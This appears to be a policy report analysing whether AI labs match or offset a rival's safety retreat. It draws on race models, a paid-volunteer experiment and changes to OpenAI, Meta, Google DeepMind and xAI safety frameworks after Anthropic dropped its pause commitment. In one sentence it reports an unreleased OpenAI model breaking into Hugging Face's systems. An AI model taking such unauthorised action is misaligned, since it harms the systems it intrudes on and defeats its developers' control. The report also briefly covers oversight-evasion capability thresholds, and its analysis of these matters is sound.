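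Gan also assumed that racing labs give half their compute to capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore isn't evidence that labs race this hard, but it does show how much a contest would have to reward speed for them to do so.

Whether rivals match or offset a competitor's speed is even less certain. We can infer only the product of κ and π from the labs' speed, but the direction of the response depends on π itself and the number of labs. Labs could move at the same speed in a very sensitive contest for a modest prize as in a less sensitive contest for a huge one, yet respond to a withdrawal in opposite ways. Anyone fitting the model to data would need to observe how labs react to each other as well as how fast they move.

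The model's fixed safety share matters at least as much for this question, because it means a lab can respond to a withdrawal only by changing its speed. The lab can't shorten its tests or weaken its safeguards, the responses that critics of Anthropic's withdrawal mostly fear. If rivals kept their speed steady but cut safety work, the true response ratio would be positive, but Gan's formulas would give zero.

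Gan fixed the safety share because customers contribute nothing to the payoff, so a lab free to choose would move the compute that serves them into safety research. To test how much this assumption matters, Gan imposed higher safety shares on every lab. At 25%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the added speed offsets part of the safety gain. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would bring it down to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

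Gan reports a second version in which the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay that removes as little as 1.7% of cumulative hazard, and the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest between labs also has to account for less of their speed, so the fitted κ falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. At that value, a one-year lead improves a lab's odds by only around 12%.

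Gan does not repeat the case of the restrained lab at this lower risk, but the same formulas give an approximate answer. If one lab slowed to the common rule's share, now 0.72%, its rivals would reduce theirs by less than one percentage point, a response ratio of almost zero. So the 0.2 calculated above depends on assuming both that AI development is extremely dangerous and that a lead is very valuable. When the danger is lower and a lead matters less, the model supports the view that rivals take the same risks regardless of what one lab does.

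When the danger is lower still, the model stops working as intended. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest can make 50% the equilibrium share, because impatience and the uncounted part of the hazard already push the labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume a takeoff at full speed. The same problem arises if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

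### More competitors

In Gan's model, the number of labs determines whether rivals match a competitor's speed or offset it, but it also affects how fast they all go to begin with. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to be catastrophic.

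Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect the outcome to be a net loss. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

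Given that result, a company in a crowded enough field could fully believe its own warnings about the dangers of AI and still abandon a pause commitment to race, though it may look insincere. Its rivals would then be wrong to conclude from the withdrawal that the danger had shrunk.

The model supports the view that rivals match a competitor's commitment rather than offset it. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. By the same logic, competitors should speed up when a company withdraws such a commitment. But this holds only if they believed the commitment, and there is little evidence that rivals believed Anthropic's promise. The paper's abstract also makes a more cautious claim, that commitment devices are among several policies that can improve welfare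 "in some environments".

Gan agrees that more labs make each one race harder, but for a somewhat different reason, because Gan gives every additional lab its own compute instead of dividing a fixed pool of resources. Under the baseline prize and contest, the hurdle for a month of delay is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to the 95% ceiling.

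In those figures, the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its full hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls slightly, so each lab in a larger field might go slower. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the same economists, finds instead that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes the race less reckless. With more players, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins. This holds when the players value winning little compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe. If they value the prize much more than survival, extra competitors can make things worse again.

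In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the least restrained player. Any player with tighter restrictions gains by loosening them to that player's level, since this improves its chance of winning without adding danger. In equilibrium, all players are equally restrained. If one developer withdrew its safeguards and became the least careful, every rival would fully match it, but this would add no risk beyond what the withdrawal had already caused. The response ratio would therefore be zero, even though the companies' policies would show a collapse of safety standards.

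The models therefore differ partly in the kind of AI danger they fit. Gan's sum suits loss of control, while Polborn's model suits misuse, or a technology with a single unknown danger point that the boldest developer reaches first.

In these models, a lab can't repeatedly adjust its speed in response to a rival's. Labs in Gan's model keep the same research share throughout, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as making once-and-for-all decisions. Real developers revise their plans every few months, so they can also slow down in the hope that a competitor will do the same, or speed up because it didn't.

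## Do rivals punish or copy a competitor that takes more risk?

A developer can make its own restraint depend on a competitor's. If it speeds up after the competitor does, outsiders can't tell whether it is punishing the competitor or copying it. But a developer that expects punishment has a reason not to take the extra risk, so the threat can keep several developers careful even if none of them carries it out.

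### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this kind of restraint. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a standstill to a maximum speed, whereas Gan's labs choose only once. A safety threshold represents the progress of alignment research and of institutions that could cope with stronger AI, and it rises at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the maximum development speed.

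The two firms face no risk of disaster while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, they share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. That risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a trailing rival adds nothing to it. Both firms care only about profit.

A firm that *races* develops at full speed, which raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. A firm that *paces* moves exactly as fast as the threshold, which carries no risk.

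Two comparisons determine what the firms do:

- If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm that also races gains (1 − *g*)α over one that paces.

Each gain has to be weighed against the annual risk of disaster. If that risk rises with distance from the threshold, the model uses an equivalent constant rate. To illustrate with invented values, suppose that the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, that a firm's own development raises its profit by 50% a year, and that its rival's development lowers that profit by 40% a year. The cutoff is then an annual risk of 5% for the first comparison and 25% for the second.

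When the risk is below 5%, permanent pacing is impossible because a firm earns more by racing, even in the worst case, where its rival races too. Above 25%, the firms can't both race forever, because each would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, but if they are already racing, neither can end the race by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Anthropic's complaint about acting alone fits this case well. But the same two firms, facing the same danger, could have held each other to a slower pace if they had both started out pacing.

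### How the threat of a race keeps both firms slow

One strategy that sustains pacing is a *grim trigger*, in which each firm paces until either one races, and then both race forever. The threat to race forever is credible when the risk is below the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races.

Suppose that in the invented example the risk is 10% a year and the discount rate is 15%. Permanent pacing is then worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, and permanent racing about 6.7 times. A firm that breaks away gives up the value of pacing for the lower value of racing if its rival notices at once. Each firm only has to believe that the other would notice and react, even if it doubts the other's good intentions.

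Firms can also sustain pacing without lasting retaliation. In the paper's other strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it. Once they are level, both pause until the threshold reaches them, and then they pace again. They pause only if the threshold is close enough. With the same numbers, they would race instead if the pause had to last more than about 3.2 years.

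### Why hidden models make restraint harder

The paper adds a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about the model and so can't react to it. A firm that starts racing can do so for the whole delay while its rival keeps to the slower pace, and it keeps the resulting lead even after the rival starts racing too.

The paper's formulas give the longest delay at which the threat still works. With the invented values, it varies widely with the danger:

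| Risk of disaster per year above the threshold | Can both firms pace permanently? | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---:|---|---|
| 3% | No | None |
| 6% | Yes | About 6 months |
| 10% | Yes | About 2.4 years |
| 15% | Yes | 5 years |
| 30% | Yes, without any threat | Any length |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before each company learns that the other has sped up. This gives Amodei's offer of such access, and Altman's promise to follow, a strategic value beyond the evaluators' findings.

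But the paper assumes that a hidden model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. That isn't a safe assumption, because an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Faster monitoring can also make restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where a firm that stops can't restart, each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop if it can detect this quickly. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile for one of them only if monitoring is much faster.

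### What a visible withdrawal would set off

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* make no announcements, and under both strategies they respond to each other's capabilities. A rival following either strategy would therefore have ignored Anthropic's new policy and changed course only if it saw the company's models improve faster than the agreed pace.

Suppose one firm breaks away, races for six months, and then wants to return to pacing. In the example with a 10% annual risk, it ends up above the threshold by three months of full-speed development. If its rival follows the forgiving strategy and notices at once, the rival speeds up too, and both firms then pause for six months. They spend one year above the threshold, and the chance of a disaster is about 9.5%. Under the grim trigger, they never slow down again, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 63%.

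As in Polborn's model, a rival that catches up adds no danger, so the response ratio is zero in the forgiving case, even though the rival has copied the firm. Under the grim trigger, the added danger comes from the firms never returning to cooperation. The firm's own six months, counting the pause that follows, add 0.1 to cumulative hazard, and the endless race adds another 0.9 over the decade. If all of that 0.9 counts as the rival's reaction, the response ratio is 9.

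These are extreme cases, and in the model a firm that expected the grim trigger wouldn't break away unless something had changed. For example, it might have come to think that the danger was lower or that its rival couldn't see what it was doing. If the rival had independently reached the same view of the danger, it would speed up at the same time, and observers might mistake this for punishment.

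The threat also depends on developers jointly holding back. If the industry was already racing in February 2026, as Kaplan suggested, Anthropic's withdrawal could not have ended a slower pace, and the model gives no reason to expect rivals to react. A company would do more harm by speeding up while several developers were actually keeping a slower pace, even if it had never made a written commitment to pause.

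An announcement can still matter by changing what rivals believe. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a competitor that would never stop, whatever anyone else did. A firm that thinks this too likely never stops either. With the values in their example and an average delay of two time units before news of a stop arrives, their formulas imply that firms race until disaster if each sees less than about a 9% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they may race forever or stop together at once. Above 17%, two willing firms are no longer certain to race forever, and racing forever becomes less likely as that chance rises.

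The boundaries are this low because the example assumes a race so dangerous that disaster occurs after one unit of time on average. The effect of a withdrawal depends on the rival's starting estimate. A rival whose estimate fell from 20% to 5% would cross both boundaries, while one whose estimate fell from 70% to 40% would stay above them. If a rival had never believed Anthropic would pause, the withdrawal would not lower its estimate.

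### Pledges that carry a penalty

Firms in these models restrain each other without promising anything. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added a promise, and a penalty for breaking it, to a model of an AI race. Researchers had already studied such pledges in other settings, including environmental agreements.

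One model uses evolutionary game theory, in which the strategies that earn the most spread because other players copy them. Players meet in pairs and choose SAFE or UNSAFE development. UNSAFE development is cheaper and 1.5 times as fast, but the player may lose everything in a setback. If the risk of a setback is below about 33%, UNSAFE play is better for the players as a group, and it spreads. Above about 78%, SAFE play is better for the group, and it spreads. Between those values, UNSAFE play spreads even though the group would do better if everyone were SAFE.

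Before a race, two players can agree to be SAFE, and the agreement holds only if both accept. Han and colleagues include five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Careful signatory | Yes | SAFE if the partner pledges, otherwise UNSAFE; never punishes |
| Punisher | Yes | The same, but also punishes a partner that breaks the pledge |
| Cheat | Yes | Always UNSAFE |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always UNSAFE |
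| Careful outsider | No | Always SAFE |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. When it works well, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's by only 0.3. Punishers then take over the population in the lower part of the middle range, and careful outsiders take over near the top of that range. If punishment slows both equally, some cheats survive.

No player punishes a firm that declines the pledge and openly takes risks. Han and colleagues intended this, so that players could move fast where the danger is low. In the middle range of danger, punishers discourage open risk-taking by refusing to be careful alone. If a firm declines the pledge, its partner plays UNSAFE too, so the firm gains no advantage in speed.

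Without the penalty, the pledge achieves nothing. A cheat can accept the agreement and race ahead unpunished while its partner slows down, as an UNSAFE player does against a SAFE one when there are no pledges. UNSAFE play would spread again in the middle range.

Withdrawal differs from a breach here because it turns a signatory into an open risk-taker. A firm can therefore avoid punishment by leaving the pledge before it speeds up, but it still loses its partner's restraint if that partner is a punisher or a careful signatory. Both firms are then UNSAFE, and the response ratio is 1 if they contribute equally to risk. If the partner is a careful outsider, its behavior doesn't change and the ratio is zero.

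Anthropic's case only partly fits this model. Much like the model, California's law penalises breaking a promise but not making a smaller one. However, Anthropic made its pause commitment alone. Apart from what companies had written into their competitor clauses, no competitor had agreed to be careful only if Anthropic was, so Anthropic's withdrawal released nobody from a shared agreement. Competitors also could not have punished Anthropic by slowing it down. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a violator's reputation as one possible sanction, which is roughly what Anthropic faced.

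### An AI race between paid volunteers

All these results depend on assumptions about how firms behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which shares an author with the 2021 work, tested a similar race on people. The experiment recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants were paired at random and told to act for two companies competing for technological supremacy.

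In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each player then saw the other's choice.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so that nobody could plan for the last one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Participants also received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn up to £5 on top of that.

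A setback wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race, and only a winner or players who tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing those earnings.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices from round 2 | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
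|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 6.8 |

If both players always chose Safe, each could expect 59 points. If both chose Unsafe instead, each could expect slightly more at the lowest risk level and much less at the two higher levels.

The data supported neither of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. A player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10% condition after their first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that condition chose Unsafe significantly more often.

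### What predicted an Unsafe choice

After these null results, the researchers looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out round 1 because no round came before it. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

In the fullest version of the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.83 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 2.7; log-odds coefficient 0.607). For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe move. This estimate applies to players who had themselves just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race.

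Other ways of analysing the same data give stronger or weaker effects:

| Analysis | Coefficient | Odds ratio | A 50% chance rises to |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One average effect in all situations | 0.832 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Effect depends on previous moves and race position | 0.607 | 1.8 | 65% |
| The same, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 | 1.3 | 57% |

The analysis with separate baselines was the one the researchers had planned in advance for their question about appetite for risk. Its estimate falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs played Unsafe more often throughout, and this analysis treats that lasting difference as a feature of the pair. This could hide real copying, because the computer paired strangers, who may have become alike by reacting to each other. But an opponent's last move could also be a reaction to the player's own earlier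 moves. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that the association doesn't establish that one move caused the next.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, refitted the main analysis to the published data and obtained 0.606. With a different statistical method, they found that the opponent's previous action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the player's own for 6%. These results confirm the calculation but aren't independent evidence, because the data came from the same participants and both original researchers worked on the new study.

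The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.34 (p = 0.048), but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate leans slightly towards more risk when ahead. A careful player who is losing ground to another careful player may be tempted to take a risk, but averaged over all situations, being behind did not raise the odds of an Unsafe choice.

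Players who opened with Unsafe also had somewhat higher odds of choosing it later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. All these factors together explain little of what players did from one round to the next.

### Strategies that copy the last move

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

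In this model, always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to open with Safe and then copy. Always choosing Safe never lasts, because an opponent can choose Unsafe once, copy the Safe moves from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that opponent runs only a 10% risk of a setback.

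The standard version of the model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at 10% and 60%, but only about 2% of the time at 90%. The volunteers still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%. The model matches their behaviour only if its simulated players are much more erratic and less responsive to payoffs. It usefully explains why copying might be advantageous, but it is weak evidence that people worked out the incentives.

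A quirk of the rules also explains why the cautious copier does well at 90%. Against an Unsafe opponent, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it never wins and never faces a setback. Coming second would not protect a real AI developer from a shared catastrophe.

### From volunteers to companies

The experiment gives a rough estimate of how strongly people match a rival's risk-taking. If the associations in the data are causal, one player's permanent switch from Safe to Unsafe would raise the other player's chance of choosing Unsafe by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the analysis. That is a response ratio of about 0.07 to 0.2, measured in Unsafe choices. The upper end matches the figure calculated from Gan's model, but the match means little because that figure measures a hazard, not choices in a game.

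The direction of the effect probably carries over to companies better than its size. People also copy each other's last move in many repeated games that have nothing to do with AI, and executives watch their competitors closely and have their own reasons to match them. But the volunteers had two minutes for each decision and £2 to win, and they never met their opponent again. A company's decision goes through boards, lawyers and safety staff, and may affect the company for years. That could make companies less impulsive than the volunteers or more determined not to lose.

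In the two-player race, each player had only one rival to copy. A developer with four close competitors might copy the most reckless, the most careful or the one nearest to it in capability. Pham and colleagues ran the race with three, four and five players, using language models as the players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model showed a clear trend, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. The results are also weak evidence about how people would behave, because the models differed so much from one another.

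A more serious difference is that the risk was private. A volunteer lost nothing when the opponent had a setback, so a reckless opponent threatened only the volunteer's chance at the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can hold back because a disaster would ruin them both, and a high enough risk rules out endless racing. The volunteers' indifference between 60% and 90% doesn't test that claim, since neither player could ruin the other.

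Finally, the volunteers had no pledge to withdraw from and no way to communicate, and they saw every risky move as soon as the round ended. Rivals saw Anthropic change a promise, but they would have had to wait for new models to find out whether its conduct had changed too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how rivals respond to open risk-taking, such as a rushed release, than to a rewritten policy.

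Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later versions. To isolate the effect of a withdrawal, an experimenter could let all players pledge to choose Safe, then cancel some pledges at random and show the opponents which ones. If the opponents became less careful before anyone had played Unsafe, they would be reacting to the cancelled pledge itself.

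## What rival developers did before and after February 2026

Researchers can't cancel real companies' pledges at random, so the closest substitute for an experiment is the record of what Anthropic's rivals wrote and did before and after 24 February 2026. If they were imitating Anthropic, their promises to halt should have held until that day and weakened afterwards. But most of the weakening in their written promises came before that day.

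### The frameworks in force on 24 February

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its four main American competitors all had safety frameworks. The dates below come from Google DeepMind for its own framework and from the Future of Life Institute for the other three.

| Date | Company and text | What had to be in place before a dangerous model went further |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Sufficient safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" |
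| 14 July 2025 | Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1 | Mitigation of any critical danger; otherwise development had to stop |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Test scores within set limits before release, unless xAI judged that the benefits outweighed the risk |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 | Adequate security before further development, and adequate safeguards against misuse before release |

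OpenAI's text was already ten months old when Anthropic withdrew, and it contained the competitor clause, so OpenAI can't have added the clause in response. If OpenAI was following Anthropic at all, it was following the similar exception that Anthropic had put in a footnote in October 2024.

xAI had the least to withdraw. It wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies, and it named nobody as responsible for the decision. The Institute still listed the August 2025 text as xAI's framework in its summer 2026 review. That fits the view that rivals take the same risks either way, but only weakly, because a company with no firm promise to halt can't show imitation by dropping one.

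Google DeepMind had already taken its rivals into account in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). When the company decides whether it has reduced the risk of misuse enough to release a model, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also accept its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models elsewhere. The company wrote that certain safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Five months later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for its withdrawal.

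### The frameworks published since

| Date | Company and text | Promise to halt, compared with the earlier text | Anthropic or competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Somewhat weaker | Neither appears in the rules on halting |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | About the same, with new conditions for misaligned models | Anthropic in a footnote; competitors' safeguards count, as before |
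| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The same, since the older framework stays in force | Neither |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewritten *Preparedness Framework* | No new text yet | OpenAI's chief scientist mentions development elsewhere, but no company |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the best candidate for a case of imitation, because it came out six weeks after the withdrawal and has softer wording on halting development. Meta had previously promised to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical danger. In the new framework, the response to critical risk is headed "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta can continue development on the condition that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

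Two pages later, Meta sets a stricter condition for the same situation. It will continue only once it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Read literally, that still requires Meta to stop if it can't find such safeguards. But Meta no longer explicitly promises to stop, and executives who wanted to continue could cite the vaguer phrase about acceptable levels.

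Meta did not adopt the distinctive features of Anthropic's version 3.0. Its rules on critical risk don't separate its own plans from recommendations to the industry, and they don't make a delay depend on having a lead over competitors. Meta compares its models with similar ones from other companies to anticipate dangers and choose tests, not to justify weaker safeguards.

Williams and Freund worried most about companies that would lower their commitments without adopting anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Meta softened its promise but also committed to publishing a preparedness report with each new frontier model it releases, setting out test results, safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It will also assess the risks of using its models internally and give the authorities a summary where appropriate. Meta's 8 April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced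 AI* (2026), called the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the reporting but not of the rule on halting.

So Meta's text gives the imitation view some support. But six weeks is a short time to rewrite a whole framework, and Meta may have settled the wording before February.

### Google DeepMind's revision

Google published its update 52 days after the withdrawal. It had replaced its earlier versions after about nine and eight months, and version 3.0 after about seven, so the withdrawal isn't needed to explain the date.

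Google DeepMind's rules on halting hardly changed. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) repeats the previous year's allowances for other companies' models and security almost word for word. Google tightened one detail by removing the words "for example", which had introduced the 2025 list of conditions for accepting a dangerous model. The list now reads as a set of requirements.

Google also extended the rules. In 2025 it described its approach to misaligned models as exploratory and attached no conditions to it. Version 3.1 adds a tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear before a model reaches one of the existing critical levels. One of the new levels concerns stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to avoid oversight and understand its circumstances. Google must now judge its security adequate before it further develops a model that reaches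 this level. Before it releases the model or uses it internally in a high-risk way, Google must also either reduce the risk to an acceptable level or conclude that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

Google did not copy Anthropic's retreat on security. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.1 of Google's safety framework recommends Security Level 4 for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic had just stopped committing to meet that level unilaterally. Google can still decide that some other level is adequate.

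*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the update an improvement overall but called its governance section thin and noted that Google still relied on its own judgement with little external accountability. Version 3.1 was the first that Google released without a press release, although the company added a short notice about it to its post on the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

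Both versions mention Anthropic in a footnote listing documents from the wider discussion of safety frameworks. In 2025 the footnote linked to a page about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 it linked instead to Anthropic's page of updates to the policy and its compliance framework for California. Google's staff evidently kept up with Anthropic's publications, which makes it more significant that they left their own conditions for halting unchanged. Judging by its written framework, Google's behaviour best fits the no-response view.

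### OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European regulators, covers smaller disasters than the company's earlier *Preparedness Framework*. The new definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the older one starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

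Under the new document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say that it will stop training when the risk is unacceptable. The older framework remains in force, so the promise to have safeguards during development at "Critical" capability is unchanged.

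OpenAI designated the new document as its official framework under California's SB 53, so the document's rule against deploying an unacceptably risky model has some legal force, though OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable.

This is the arrangement that Gallagher worried Anthropic's rivals would copy, with one document for the law and more ambitious promises in a voluntary one. Some of OpenAI's wording also resembles Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's compliance document, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company decides whether leftover risk is acceptable by reviewing "risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which incorporate safety margins. OpenAI describes its own procedure with the same seven words, also followed by safety margins. This is the closest match between Anthropic's wording and a rival's in these documents, but much of the vocabulary comes from the European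 code, which asks companies for risk tiers and safety margins, so the companies' lawyers could have written similar sentences independently. Anthropic's compliance document also predates the withdrawal, so copying it would not be imitating the withdrawal.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 is the main outside attempt to compare the companies. The Institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how to weight each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

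| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

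Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The tables give it a C, but the Institute's text gives it a C+ in one place. The two editions also differ slightly, because the Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

Among the four companies that the Institute accuses of retreating from pause pledges, only OpenAI received a lower overall grade than in winter. The other companies whose grades fell, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, had no comparable pledge to withdraw. If Anthropic's example had done broad damage, one might expect grades to fall mainly at companies that had made pledges. But the overall grades cover far more than pledges, and the Institute doesn't compare its grades for safety frameworks with those in the previous edition. xAI's failing grade also reflects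 its missing survey response and reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

Five months after its withdrawal, Anthropic still had the index's best grade for its safety framework, although one reviewer thought the withdrawal had undermined every other developer's framework. A competitor reading the index would see that Anthropic was criticized for withdrawing but not heavily penalized.

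The Institute's finding about pause pledges names three rivals, but the dates of the evidence are a problem for two of them. Its case against OpenAI rests on the *Preparedness Framework*, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. OpenAI published it ten months before Anthropic's withdrawal. The Institute did not list the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* among the texts it compared, although OpenAI had published it six days before the cut-off.

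One reviewer wrote that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. But the conditions for continuing development were nearly the same in September 2025 as in April 2026, so any major softening probably happened before version 3.0. Readers also disagree about what counts as a pause commitment. In December 2025, when version 3.0 was in force, METR still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

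Meta is therefore the only one of the three rivals whose retreat clearly came after Anthropic's. The Institute says little about it except that Meta "has also backslid on pause commitments". It urges Anthropic and Google to reverse their retreats on pausing, but its main recommendations to Meta and OpenAI deal with other matters.

The Institute also reports that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Its evidence fits a shared cause at least as well as imitation, because several companies were rewriting their policies for the same regulators. At least two of Anthropic's rivals also had policies that already took competitors' actions into account.

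### Testing and releases

A company can become less careful about safety without changing its written policy, so the wording of frameworks shows only part of how rivals responded. If Anthropic's withdrawal put competitive pressure on rivals, we would expect them to have tested their models for less time and released them sooner.

The evidence on how long companies test their models and how soon they release new ones is poor. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures either, and release dates have become harder to interpret. According to the Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A gap between releases after June may therefore reflect a government order as much as a company's own caution.

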